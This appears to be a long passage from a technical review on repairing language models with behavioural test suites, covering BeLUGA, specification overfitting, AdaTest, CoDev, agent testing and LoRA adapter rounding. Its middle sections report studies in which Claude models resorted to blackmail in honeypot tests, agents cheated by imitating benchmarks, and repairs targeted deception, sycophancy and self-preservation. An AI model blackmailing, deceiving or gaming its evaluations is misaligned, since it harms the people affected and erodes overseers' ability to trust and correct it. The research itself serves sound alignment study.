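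Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven alternatives to plain fine-tuning, which makes 24 combinations of method and training procedure for each task. For sentiment, 22 combinations had a significantly higher G than the baseline on held-out functionalities, by up to 18.44 points, and 20 did on held-out classes, by up to 12.84. For paraphrases, the best gains were 6.91 points on held-out functionalities and 2.19 on held-out classes, where only seven combinations improved. For reading, a third of the combinations improved on held-out functionalities, by at most 4.70 points, and none improved significantly on held-out classes.

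### Adding general data to the repair

Averaged over the three tasks and all eight methods, the scores on general data were 67.52 when models were trained on the suite last, 76.33 when they were trained on a single mixture, and 87.98 when they were trained on general data and then on the mixture. The individual results don't support concluding from these averages that a single mixture is only a partial solution and that the two-stage procedure is much better.

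The average for one mixture is low mainly because two of the eight methods did badly with it, averaging 54 and 40. With plain fine-tuning, one mixture averaged 89.5 on general data, slightly above the two-stage procedure at 88.7 and the untouched baseline at 89.2. The average for "suite last" also combines very different results on SQuAD, where five of the eight methods ended below 4% and the other three above 83%. The damage was milder on the other two tasks, with averages of 82 for sentiment and 88 for paraphrases.

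The firm conclusion is that training should include general data while the model learns from the suite. Whether the model also needs a separate first stage on general data depends on the method. Luz de Araujo (2025), in *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, still recommends the two stages. They have a practical advantage, since a developer who finds a bug usually already has a trained model to start from.

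### What the more elaborate methods added

Two of the seven alternatives are standard forms of *regularisation*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. One is an L2 penalty on large weights. The other is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Luz de Araujo and Roth raised the dropout rate from the usual 0.1 to 0.3.

*Linear probing* trains only the final layer, which turns BERT's internal representation of a text into a label. A variant starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes all the weights.

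The other three are *domain generalisation* methods, which make use of training data that come from several sources, or "environments". Here each functionality counted as one environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. Group-DRO reduces the loss in whichever environment currently has the highest. Fish favours weight changes that help in several environments at once.

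The table shows G averaged over the three tasks and the four kinds of suite score. The baseline is 71.74.

| Method | Suite last | One mixture | General, then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.21 | 78.52 | 78.77 |
| L2 penalty | 53.19 | 78.36 | 78.75 |
| More dropout | 54.67 | 78.81 | 79.17 |
| Linear probing | 72.61 | 48.06 | 72.66 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 54.60 | 78.29 | 78.51 |
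| IRM | 74.91 | 45.82 | 76.34 |
| Group-DRO | 52.64 | 71.04 | 76.86 |
| Fish | 78.39 | 71.76 | 78.86 |

With plain fine-tuning, adding general data to the final stage raised the score by more than 22 points. Once general data was included, the best alternative beat plain fine-tuning by 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one method over another.

Fish helped when the model trained on the suite last, keeping the SQuAD score at 84.03, so it might suit a developer who no longer has the general data. But it didn't prevent all the damage, and the sentiment model's score still fell from 91.74 to 84.63.

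The domain generalisation methods did badly with one mixture because they treated the general data as a single environment among as many as 54, so the model probably saw too little of it. Linear probing did badly with this mixture because it froze BERT before BERT had learned the task. When the model had already trained on general data, linear probing did very little harm to general performance, scoring 92.20 on SST-2. But it raised the pass rate on seen sentiment functionalities only from 61% to about 69%.

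Luz de Araujo and Roth didn't tune the settings specific to each method, so that every method had the same computing budget. Some methods might look stronger with better settings.

### Models that gave the same answer to everything

A sentiment model trained on general data and then only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95.18% of the SST-2 test sentences as negative, although only 47.25% were. On the suite's minimum functionality tests, it labelled just 0.29% as negative, when the true figure was 43.42%.

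The model had learned a *degenerate solution*, a way to satisfy the training objective without doing the task. A model that always predicts "negative" passes every invariance test, because its answer never changes, and every directional test, because those fail only when the prediction moves the wrong way. Nothing in the training data penalised this. The paraphrase model was partly protected because its directional tests come with correct labels. After the same kind of training, it labelled 58.70% of ordinary question pairs as different, close to the true 63.25%.

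The collapse in reading comprehension is more surprising, since the reading models did train on tests with correct answers and answered those almost perfectly. But on the invariance tests and on ordinary SQuAD questions, some models gave the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. The source of the tests probably explains this. The reading suite's minimum functionality tests are short passages built from templates, such as one about an intern and an editor. Its invariance tests are real SQuAD questions with small changes, such as typos. The two kinds of text are easy to distinguish, and during the repair SQuAD-like text appeared only in tests that accept any consistent answer. A model could therefore learn to find answers in template passages and to give merely consistent answers on anything that looked like Wikipedia.

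This would also explain why mixing in general data works so well here. The mixture contains the same sort of SQuAD text with the correct answers, so training penalises a model that always gives the same answer. Developers can easily catch this failure by counting how often the repaired model gives each answer on general data and comparing that with how often each answer is correct.

### Similar wording, opposite labels

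Holding out a whole class usually makes a test harder than holding out one functionality, but sometimes makes it easier. The paraphrase suite has a functionality for relations that work both ways, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question. Another covers relations that work in only one direction, so "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are different questions. The templates are almost identical apart from the relation.

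If the training data include the dating questions but not the lying ones, a model can learn that swapping two names never changes the meaning. It then passes all the dating tests and fails all the lying tests. If the data include neither, the model has no chance to learn this rule and does better on the lying tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth call this *negative transfer*, where learning one thing worsens performance on another.

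The same thing happened to McCoy and colleagues' model with passive sentences and to the hate speech classifiers with unusual spelling. A developer who wants to repair one side of a contrast should therefore train on both sides, even if the model already gets the other side right.

Training on some functionalities can also improve related ones. Reading models handled questions about possessive pronouns better after training on the other functionalities in the same class, which cover personal pronouns and the words "former" and "latter". They rarely improved when the whole class was left out of training. An average over held-out functionalities combines such gains with losses like the one on the lying questions, so it can look stable while individual behaviours change a lot.

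Mistakes in a test suite matter more when the suite is used as training data. In the published paraphrase suite, the questions about one-way relations had the wrong label, so "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" counted as a duplicate of "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?". Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected this before training. If they had not, the model would have learned the error, and its pass rate would have risen as a result.

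### Specification overfitting

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods then available. They presented BeLUGA as a way to measure whether better methods were making such training safe. They later applied the same held-out analysis to instructions in a prompt.

They have since named the more general problem *specification overfitting*, which occurs when a system gets better at a measurable target, such as a test suite, while getting worse at its main task, at the broader goal behind the target, or at some other requirement. Luz de Araujo compares it to teaching to the test in schools. He distinguishes it from gaming a badly designed measure, because developers can damage a model's accuracy or its resistance to attack by optimising for even a good measure of fairness.

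Researchers often don't check how improving one property affects others. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured some property in addition to performance on the main task. In 62, the researchers tried to improve that property, but they checked the effect on other measures in only 48. In 59, they gave no advice on how developers should use the results.

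Roth and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on the unstated assumption that adapting a system to meet a technical standard won't harm its overall performance. The reading model that passed 90% of its tests is a clear counterexample, though an extreme one.

### Evidence from larger models

BERT is tiny by current standards and had to learn each task from the training data. A large language model already has most of the abilities that a suite tests, so a repair might strengthen a general principle the model has already learned rather than teach it a new rule about the wording. No one seems to have repeated the full BeLUGA analysis on a current large model, but several experiments from 2026 address parts of it.

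Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in *honeypot* tests, fictional situations in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of an AI refusing to use such means in similar situations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they improved the responses so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

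Training on test-like situations brought no such improvement on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. This resembles BeLUGA's gap between seen and held-out behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that such a repair makes the remaining problems harder to detect, because the test that revealed them is no longer a reliable check. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

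Training on conversations quite unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of test-like situations had, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. BeLUGA only compared different uses of the suite's own examples, so it couldn't have found this option.

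In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results for held-out tests. They had AI agents design repairs for ten failures, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure but couldn't train on their data. For all ten failures, the top-scoring repair also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents targeted only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to unseen benchmarks.

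The hidden benchmark measured the same failure as the others, so it is closer to a held-out functionality than to a held-out class. BERT often generalised to held-out functionalities too. Chen and colleagues also checked knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, but they rejected a repair only if the repaired model scored clearly below the original, so a repair could pass despite small losses. They excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating, and one common method was building training data that imitated the benchmark.

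Which behaviours a repair spreads to may depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also made it show a second, untargeted behaviour, but only if previous training had linked the two. If this holds more widely, the classes in a test suite are a poor guide to how far a repair will spread, because people group functionalities by meaning and a model may have connected them differently.

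The advice to mix in general data has held up on a much larger model, but the source of the data mattered. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on responses written by Claude. This reduced its self-interested misbehaviour in fictional scenarios but also lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Mixing in ordinary instructions that Qwen had answered itself recovered most of the lost score and kept the repair. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not restore the score. For a model of this kind, general data apparently has to resemble the model's own way of answering, and good answers from elsewhere may not work.

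The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's own answers only after the repair, the science score recovered but the misbehaviour began to return. In BeLUGA, training on the suite last had damaged the general task instead. Mixing Qwen's answers into the repair training from the start avoided both problems, although the evidence that this preserved the model's ability comes mainly from that one set of science questions.

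## Finding more failures and choosing the repair data

A developer repairing a model often starts with only a handful of wrong answers. A template can turn them into hundreds of training examples, but the model may then learn a rule about the template, as the classifiers trained on HateCheck did. To prevent that, the training set needs differently worded inputs that trigger the same error, and similar-looking inputs that need the opposite answer. Developers can't think of all of these in advance, so several methods from 2022 and 2023 find them by checking what the model gets wrong at each stage of the repair.

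### AdaTest's search for failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divided the work between a person and a language model, GPT-3. GPT-3 could write hundreds of tests quickly, but many were invalid. People write tests slowly but can tell at a glance whether one is valid. Their tool, AdaTest, works in rounds:

1. The user supplies a few tests on one topic, such as neutral statements about immigration that a sentiment model shouldn't label negative. The model may pass all of them.
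2. The program puts seven of the topic's tests into a prompt, usually with the worst failures last, where they influence GPT-3 most. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more.
3. The program runs these on the target model and ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. They go into the next prompt.

Each round starts from harder tests than the last. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment model handled correctly. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated 94% likely to be positive.

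Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The topics included some where the published CheckList tests had found almost no failures. For example, the commercial model labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral.

In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when writing their own sentences and watching the score change. They always worked unaided first, so practice explains some of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. The choice of tester also mattered. When participants wrote on behalf of the opposite political side, people from that side were half as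 likely to accept the statements as something they might post.

### Repairing in rounds

To repair the model, the user fine-tunes it on the collected tests, mixed equally with original training data, and then searches for failures again. The first repair often overcorrects. After training on neutral statements about immigration, a RoBERTa model also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The user found such errors in the next search and added negative statements to the training set.

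Ribeiro and Lundberg compared training on AdaTest's tests with training on CheckList's templates. They chose six failing topics from the paraphrase suite and six from the sentiment suite. For each topic, they used either 50 template examples or the tests from repeated AdaTest rounds. They ran AdaTest until new failures became hard to find, which took three or four rounds and produced about 50 tests per topic. The AdaTest data repaired the chosen topics and some others, and in the vast majority of cases it didn't break any topics. The template data often broke other topics.

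The later AdaTest rounds must have contributed to the difference, because data from the first round alone also tended to break other topics, even though GPT-3's sentences were more varied than the templates. The later rounds also helped on two harder datasets from other sources, PAWS and DynaSent. PAWS contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent contains difficult sentences for sentiment analysis.

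| Accuracy, % | Before | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, general data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, general data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On PAWS, a yes-or-no task, the template repair made the model much less accurate. The AdaTest repair improved its accuracy, but only to 53.8%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

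AdaTest also helped a company team that was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to generate repair data, which raised the model's F1 from 51.4 to 65.6 on one new dataset. When one team member instead spent about three hours making repairs with AdaTest, F1 rose to 77.3. One round of repairs taught the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, but the model then wrongly flagged "the event will be attended by the dean" too. The next round corrected this.

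### Few-shot debugging

AdaTest needs a person in every round. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, found a way to choose the contrasting examples automatically, from data the developer already has. Their method starts with ten examples of the bug:

1. Fine-tune the model on the ten examples until it gets them all right.
2. Go through the original training data in random order and collect 20 examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
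3. Discard the new model and return to the old weights.
4. Fine-tune on all 30 examples until the model gets them all right.

The first round of training is used only to find which existing knowledge the repair endangers. A random sample would rarely include examples of that knowledge. In the paraphrase task, finding 20 endangered examples required searching about 6,000 question pairs, a sixtieth of the training set, so 20 random pairs would probably have contained none.

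Malon and colleagues tested the method with BERT on 13 sets of test cases: five from HANS, five from CheckList's paraphrase suite and three from its sentiment suite. The table gives average accuracy on new cases of the same bug, followed by accuracy on the original task. The times are for one of the HANS bugs.

| Training | HANS: bug / task | Paraphrase: bug / task | Sentiment: bug / task | Time |
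|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 83.8 | 0.3 / 91.3 | 61.9 / 92.5 | – |
| Bug examples only | 98.6 / 81.2 | 89.4 / 91.0 | 82.1 / 91.5 | 11 seconds |
| Bug examples, with a penalty for changed predictions on random training data | 100.0 / 82.3 | 100.0 / 90.8 | 79.2 / 91.7 | 15 seconds |
| Bug and endangered examples | 97.2 / 83.7 | 93.9 / 91.2 | 88.5 / 90.6 | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining, bug examples mixed in | 40.3 / 83.5 | 95.8 / 91.2 | 86.1 / 92.0 | 3.5 hours |
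| Full retraining, half of each batch bug examples | 95.6 / 83.6 | 100.0 / 91.2 | 74.9 / 92.7 | 7 hours (estimate) |

Two further baselines, which limited the size of the weight change, did about as well as training on the bug examples alone.

On HANS, adding the endangered examples prevented almost all the damage to the original task, and it took seconds, compared with hours for retraining. The sentiment results are less favourable. On a set that tests whether the writer's own opinion outweighs other people's, the method raised accuracy from 61.6% to 77.7%, more than any other method, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. The advantage was also smaller with ELECTRA than with BERT. Among the fast methods, it had the best accuracy on the original task for 11 of the 13 sets with BERT, including one tie, but for only seven with ELECTRA.

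These figures are better evidence about preserving performance on the original task than about learning the behaviour. The new cases came from the same templates as the ten bug examples, which Malon and colleagues acknowledge makes the bugs easier to learn. Every example in a HANS set also has the same correct label, so a model could pass by always giving that label to sentences with that structure. The endangered examples guard against this only if the original training data contains similar sentences with other labels.

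### Interference between repairs

A model in use accumulates many repairs, and each can undo earlier ones. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, call this interference. In their example, a model takes three numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. When several sets of weights fit its data, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

The original data contains the input (0, 1, 1) with the answer 2. A user teaches the model a new concept, in which the first two numbers are always equal, by giving it (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2. A model trained only on the concept gets the weights (1, 1, 0) and ignores the third number. A model trained on both examples gets the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) and answers both correctly. But the two models disagree on the input (0, 0, 1), where the combined model predicts 2/3 and the concept model predicts 0.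 If the user confirms that 0 is right, adding this missing example changes the combined model's weights to (0, 2, 0), which work for both the concept and the original data.

Khani and Ribeiro's tool, CoDev, applies the same idea to text. It trains a small *local* model on each concept and a *global* model on everything, and GPT-3 writes sentences on which the two are likely to disagree. The user labels these sentences, and each label corrects whichever model was wrong. When the two stop disagreeing, CoDev compares the global model with the local models of all earlier concepts, and the user labels more sentences where new disagreements appear. To protect the original task, CoDev also looks for training examples on which the original and current models disagree.

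Khani and Ribeiro began with six paraphrase concepts that AdaTest had supposedly fixed, and CoDev soon found about five more kinds of bug in each. For each of two pairs of concepts, they then compared a model trained on the first concept with one trained on both, and labelled 50 cases of the first concept on which the models disagreed. They left out cases that were invalid, off-topic or unclear.

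| Pair of concepts | Repair data | Broken by the second concept | Fixed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to conflict | AdaTest | 24 | 2 |
| Likely to conflict | CoDev | 7 | 5 |
| Similar | AdaTest | 18 | 18 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 | 20 |

CoDev's data caused less interference here, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. CoDev started with AdaTest's data and added to it, so it had more labels. The counts also don't include how often the two models disagreed, which affects the total damage.

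In a separate experiment, Khani and Ribeiro tested whether CoDev can recover from misleading examples. They started with ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. After they added 50 more reviews with the same bias, accuracy on unbiased reviews was 80.7%, slightly below the unrepaired model's 82.6%. When they instead added 50 reviews that CoDev found, accuracy was 94.5%. A highly accurate model did the labelling in place of a user.

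CoDev's benefit seems to come mostly from generating new text. When it could only choose among existing examples, it averaged 91.9% on two inference concepts, compared with 91.6% for the much simpler method of choosing the examples the model was least certain about. CoDev also can't settle disagreements between users who want different labels for the same sentence.

### Evidence from image models

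*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) adapted AdaTest to images. In the resulting tool, AdaVision, the user describes a group of images, such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matches from a collection of five billion. The user marks the model's errors, and later searches look for similar images. In a study with 40 people, participants found almost twice as many failures this way as by searching with descriptions alone. They discovered, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

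The repair experiment has a useful control that the text studies lack. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier on 600 images from 30 groups that it often misclassified. Each image showed one of six objects, such as a lemon or a broom. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same classifier on 600 ordinary images of the same objects.

| Accuracy, % | Before | Ordinary images | AdaVision images |
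|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 groups | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| The same groups, images from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrasting groups | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, the original task | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

Ordinary images produced more than half of the improvement on the 30 groups, so without this control the search for failures would have seemed more effective than it was. Gao and colleagues used the contrasting groups to check for overcorrection. The classifier had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they tested it on pictures of consommé and found no sign that it had simply stopped using that label. They warn that smaller models may forget more.

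They also compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a model's errors and writes the descriptions without human help. The classifier failed 28% of the time on new images matching AdaVision's descriptions and 7% to 9% of the time on those matching Domino's, excluding the many Domino descriptions that made no sense or left out the object.

### Automatic tests for chat models and agents

*AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that automated part of this work for Facebook's virtual assistant. It selected the requests on which its model had the lowest confidence, had people label them, and then looked for the cause of each error. If the training data contained the same request with a different label, the system reported a possible labelling mistake, which happened surprisingly often. If the request wasn't in the training data, the system made a template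 from it and generated more examples. It corrected 65% of the identified bugs automatically. Checking the labels first is sensible because more training data won't help if the model's answer was already correct.

Language models can now do much of the searching and checking themselves. *ProbeLLM* alternates between looking for failures on new topics and varying questions that a model has already got wrong. To decide which earlier question v to build on, it calculates

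p + β √(log N / n),

where p is the share of v's variations that the model got wrong, n is how often the program has used v, N is how often it has used the question that v came from, and β sets how much it favours questions it has rarely used. It then groups similar failures and describes each group with the help of nearby questions that the model answered correctly, which show where the failure stops. A test costs less than ten cents. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. The wrong ones can do more harm than that figure suggests, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have failed.

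*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest successor to AdaTest for agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a booking. A bank's agent, for example, may change an account only after the customer has correctly given two of four personal details. The method infers such rules from the agent's replies in trial conversations, because agents often explain their refusals. It then writes a test for each rule and alters it, perhaps by leaving out one of the details, to make a contrasting test in which the agent should behave differently.

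Across four kinds of agent, 63% to 83% of these tests were valid and based on a rule the agent actually had. Lin and colleagues also planted eight faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. The tests caught all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. An earlier tool, AgentEval, caught five airline faults and two retail faults, but with less than a third as many tests. The study didn't train an agent on the tests.

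Broader behaviours such as flattery or deception rarely have a single correct answer. Petri is a widely used tool for testing them. One language model runs the test by playing the user and the surroundings, a second is the model under test, and a third scores the conversation. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Petri comes with 173 starting instructions and 38 scoring scales, some for harmless traits such as humour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that the public version often produced unrealistic conversations, so it used a custom-built simulation of a coding assistant at work instead. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the results can depend on the background material given to the testing model.

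Researchers mostly use these tools to measure repairs, and a fair before-and-after comparison needs the same tests each time. De la Fuente and Conmy used a related tool, Petri Bloom, to generate 36 scenarios about self-preservation, then tested every model on the same 36. When the tool adapts its tests to the model, the results can't be compared directly, so *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) searched for failures in several models separately, pooled the 50 most worrying prompts from each, and ran every model on the whole pool.

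Most measured repairs using automatically generated tests have been on tasks with checkable answers. ProbeLLM used reinforcement learning to repair a model, rewarding correct answers on a mix of questions the model had previously got wrong and right. The questions used to measure the improvement came from the same kind of search as the training questions, so they don't show whether the repair also fixed other kinds of failure.

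*Beyond Static Rules* (2026) tested whether failures found in one model can help repair another. Its search tool, SAGE, looks for questions that a model translates wrongly into database queries. The researchers used failure patterns from Google's Gemma 3 to create 1,580 training examples for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from a different developer. SAGE needed an average of 3.61 attempts to find a failure before the repair and 4.59 after it. Gemma's failures therefore helped repair Qwen, but SAGE could still find failures easily.

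## Correcting large language models by further training

A developer who finds that a classifier has mislabelled a negated sentence knows the right label and can train the classifier on it. Failures are harder to define in a large model that writes free text or works through a task in many steps. Training the model to correct them also puts many more abilities at risk.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with their beliefs, as a failure at the boundary between supporting the user and telling the truth. Encouraging a nervous student is helpful and praising the student's faulty proof is sycophantic, but many replies fall in between. The same sentence can be fine in one conversation and sycophantic in another, so simple templates can't generate examples of sycophancy as CheckList's templates do for negation.

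An agent's failures can be scattered over a long series of actions. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) describe coding agents that reason well but repeat a command that has already failed, or declare a task complete before meeting every requirement. In the largest group of runs they collected for training, the median run had 64 turns. A test at the end of such a run can show that the agent failed, but not which turn to correct.

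Further training can weaken a model's other abilities. Sandha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which training Llama-2-7B to follow coding instructions caused more forgetting on general benchmarks than any other setting tried, and the forgetting grew as training went on. Narrow training can also produce broad misbehaviour, which inoculation prompting addresses.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

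Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to restrict what training can change. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights that multiply the numbers passing through the model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, A and B, so that the model calculates with

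W + sBA

in place of W. If W turns m numbers into n numbers, then A has r rows and m columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The developer chooses the *rank* r, usually a small number, and a fixed scale factor s. Together A and B form the adapter.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many.

Training fewer numbers limits the changes the adapter can make. At rank 1, for example, B might be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 0, −1). The rows of their product are (3, 0, −1), (6, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine the changes to nine weights, and every row is a multiple of A, so training can't adjust the weights independently. At rank 32, each row is a weighted sum of the 32 rows of A, which allows many more patterns of change but still far fewer than full fine-tuning does.

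B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it into the model by calculating W + sBA once and storing the result as ordinary weights. A merged model runs as fast as the original.

### Whether adapters prevent forgetting

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which BERT learned several tasks one after another. With full fine-tuning, BERT lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with only 0.6 with LoRA. But its final accuracy over all the tasks was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%. BERT must therefore have learned much more with full fine-tuning in the first place, so it had less to forget with LoRA.

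Biderman and colleagues found the same trade-off in large models, and researchers often cite their study as evidence that LoRA protects a model from forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers a different explanation. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the new task best, but full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at lower rates. In experiments with GPT-2, a small, early language model, there was always a fully fine-tuned version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. When the comparison included only each method's best rate for learning, LoRA again seemed to forget less.

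An adapter may therefore protect a model mainly by keeping the change small, which a developer can also do in other ways. This protection is incomplete. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with LoRA still lose general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and proposes an extra penalty on changes to the adapter, weighted by an estimate of how uncertain each adapter weight is.

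### Training an agent's actions and leaving its reasoning alone

Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI tried to make the smallest possible repair to Nemotron-3.5, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before each action. Their training data consisted of 1,590 runs in which a stronger model had completed a programming task and passed the task's own checks.

Training Nemotron to imitate everything the stronger model wrote would mostly have taught it the stronger model's style of reasoning. Nemotron's reasoning was already good, so they divided each run into three parts and treated each part differently:

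| Part of the run | Share of tokens | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Context, such as instructions, tool outputs and earlier turns | 83% | No loss |
| Reasoning in the turns used for training | 11% | Penalty for drifting from the original model |
| Actions, meaning the end of the reasoning, the command and the end-of-turn marker | Under 6% | Ordinary training loss |

The ordinary loss is again the cross-entropy, −log p, averaged over the action tokens, where p is the probability Nemotron gives to the stronger model's token. To calculate the penalty, the training program goes through the reasoning tokens in each run and averages

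log p_original − log p_new.

If this average, R, is zero, the reasoning is as likely overall as it was before training. The penalty is

100 × (e^R − R − 1),

which is zero when R is zero and positive when R moves in either direction. An R of 0.01, which means the reasoning has become about 1% less likely per token, costs 0.005. An R of 0.1 costs 0.52, so ten times the drift costs about a hundred times as much.

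When changes are averaged over a run, increases in the probability of some reasoning tokens can cancel out decreases in others and go unpenalized. Sandha and colleagues accepted this drawback because, in tests on a smaller model, a penalty on each token mostly picked up random numerical noise.

During training, R stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.0035, and the penalty made up less than 0.5% of the loss. They conclude that the reasoning stayed in place mainly because the ordinary loss didn't apply to it and the update was small. The penalty may have been a sensible precaution, but this experiment provides little evidence that it was needed.

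They also limited how far the weights could move. They divided the *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squares) of the change in the released weights by the norm of the original weights, and aimed for a ratio of about 0.003%. The loss doesn't enforce this limit. Instead, they used a low learning rate, went through the data once, trained an adapter with about 0.05% as many weights as the model, and then chose a saved version whose change was near the target.

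The target itself came from trying four saved versions on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands:

| Training step | Relative change in weights | Tasks solved, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0022% | 46 |
| 100 | 0.0031% | 52.5 |
| 125 | 0.0038% | 51 |
| 158 | 0.0044% | 49 |

The result for step 100 is an average of four runs, and the others come from one run each. The apparent decline after step 100 could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that a larger repair would have done harm.

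### Why rounding erases small updates

A change this small may be lost when the model is saved, because merging an adapter rounds every weight to a number that the storage format can represent. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the adapter should raise a weight from 1 to 1.003, the weight rounds back to 1 and that part of the repair disappears. An increase to 1.005 rounds up to 1.0078, so the weight changes more than intended.

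The effect on a whole matrix is easier to see in units of one rounding step. Suppose an adapter should move one weight by 0.6 of a step and 100 others by 0.3 of a step. The norm of this update is

√(0.6² + 100 × 0.3²) = √9.36 ≈ 3.06.

After rounding, the first weight has moved by a full step and the others haven't moved. The update's norm is now 1, which is 33% of its original value, even though only one of the 101 weights has changed. The update also points in a very different direction. Its cosine similarity with the intended update is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

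The real update to Nemotron was similar. The typical intended change to a weight was only 1.5% of a rounding step, and 2.6% of the weights in the affected matrices changed. In BF16, 34% of the norm remained, with a cosine similarity of 0.26.

Companies also release models in coarser formats, which need less memory and are cheaper to run. NVIDIA's "4-bit" release of Nemotron stores some weights in 8 bits and others in 4. The steps of its 8-bit format are 16 times as large as those of BF16, so even the largest update in the example above would be less than 4% of a step, and rounding would erase every update. When Sandha and colleagues merged their BF16 adapter into this release, 7% of the norm survived overall. None survived in the 4-bit parts, and between 8% and 12% survived in the 8-bit parts, where a few updates were large enough not to be rounded away.

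Merging produces no error message, and the resulting model runs normally, so a developer who tests only the unmerged adapter could release a model without the repair. Other kinds of repair carry the same risk. Sandha and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which converting a model to 4 bits undid small updates meant to make it forget something.

### Training with the rounding included

A larger update would survive rounding better, but it would defeat the purpose of changing the model as little as possible. Sandha and colleagues instead developed *merge-aware fine-tuning*. At every training step, the program rounds W + sBA to the release format and calculates the loss with the rounded weights. It keeps A and B at high precision so that tiny changes can add up over many steps. Once the accumulated change to a weight passes half a rounding step, the rounded weight moves to the next available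 number and the change affects the loss.

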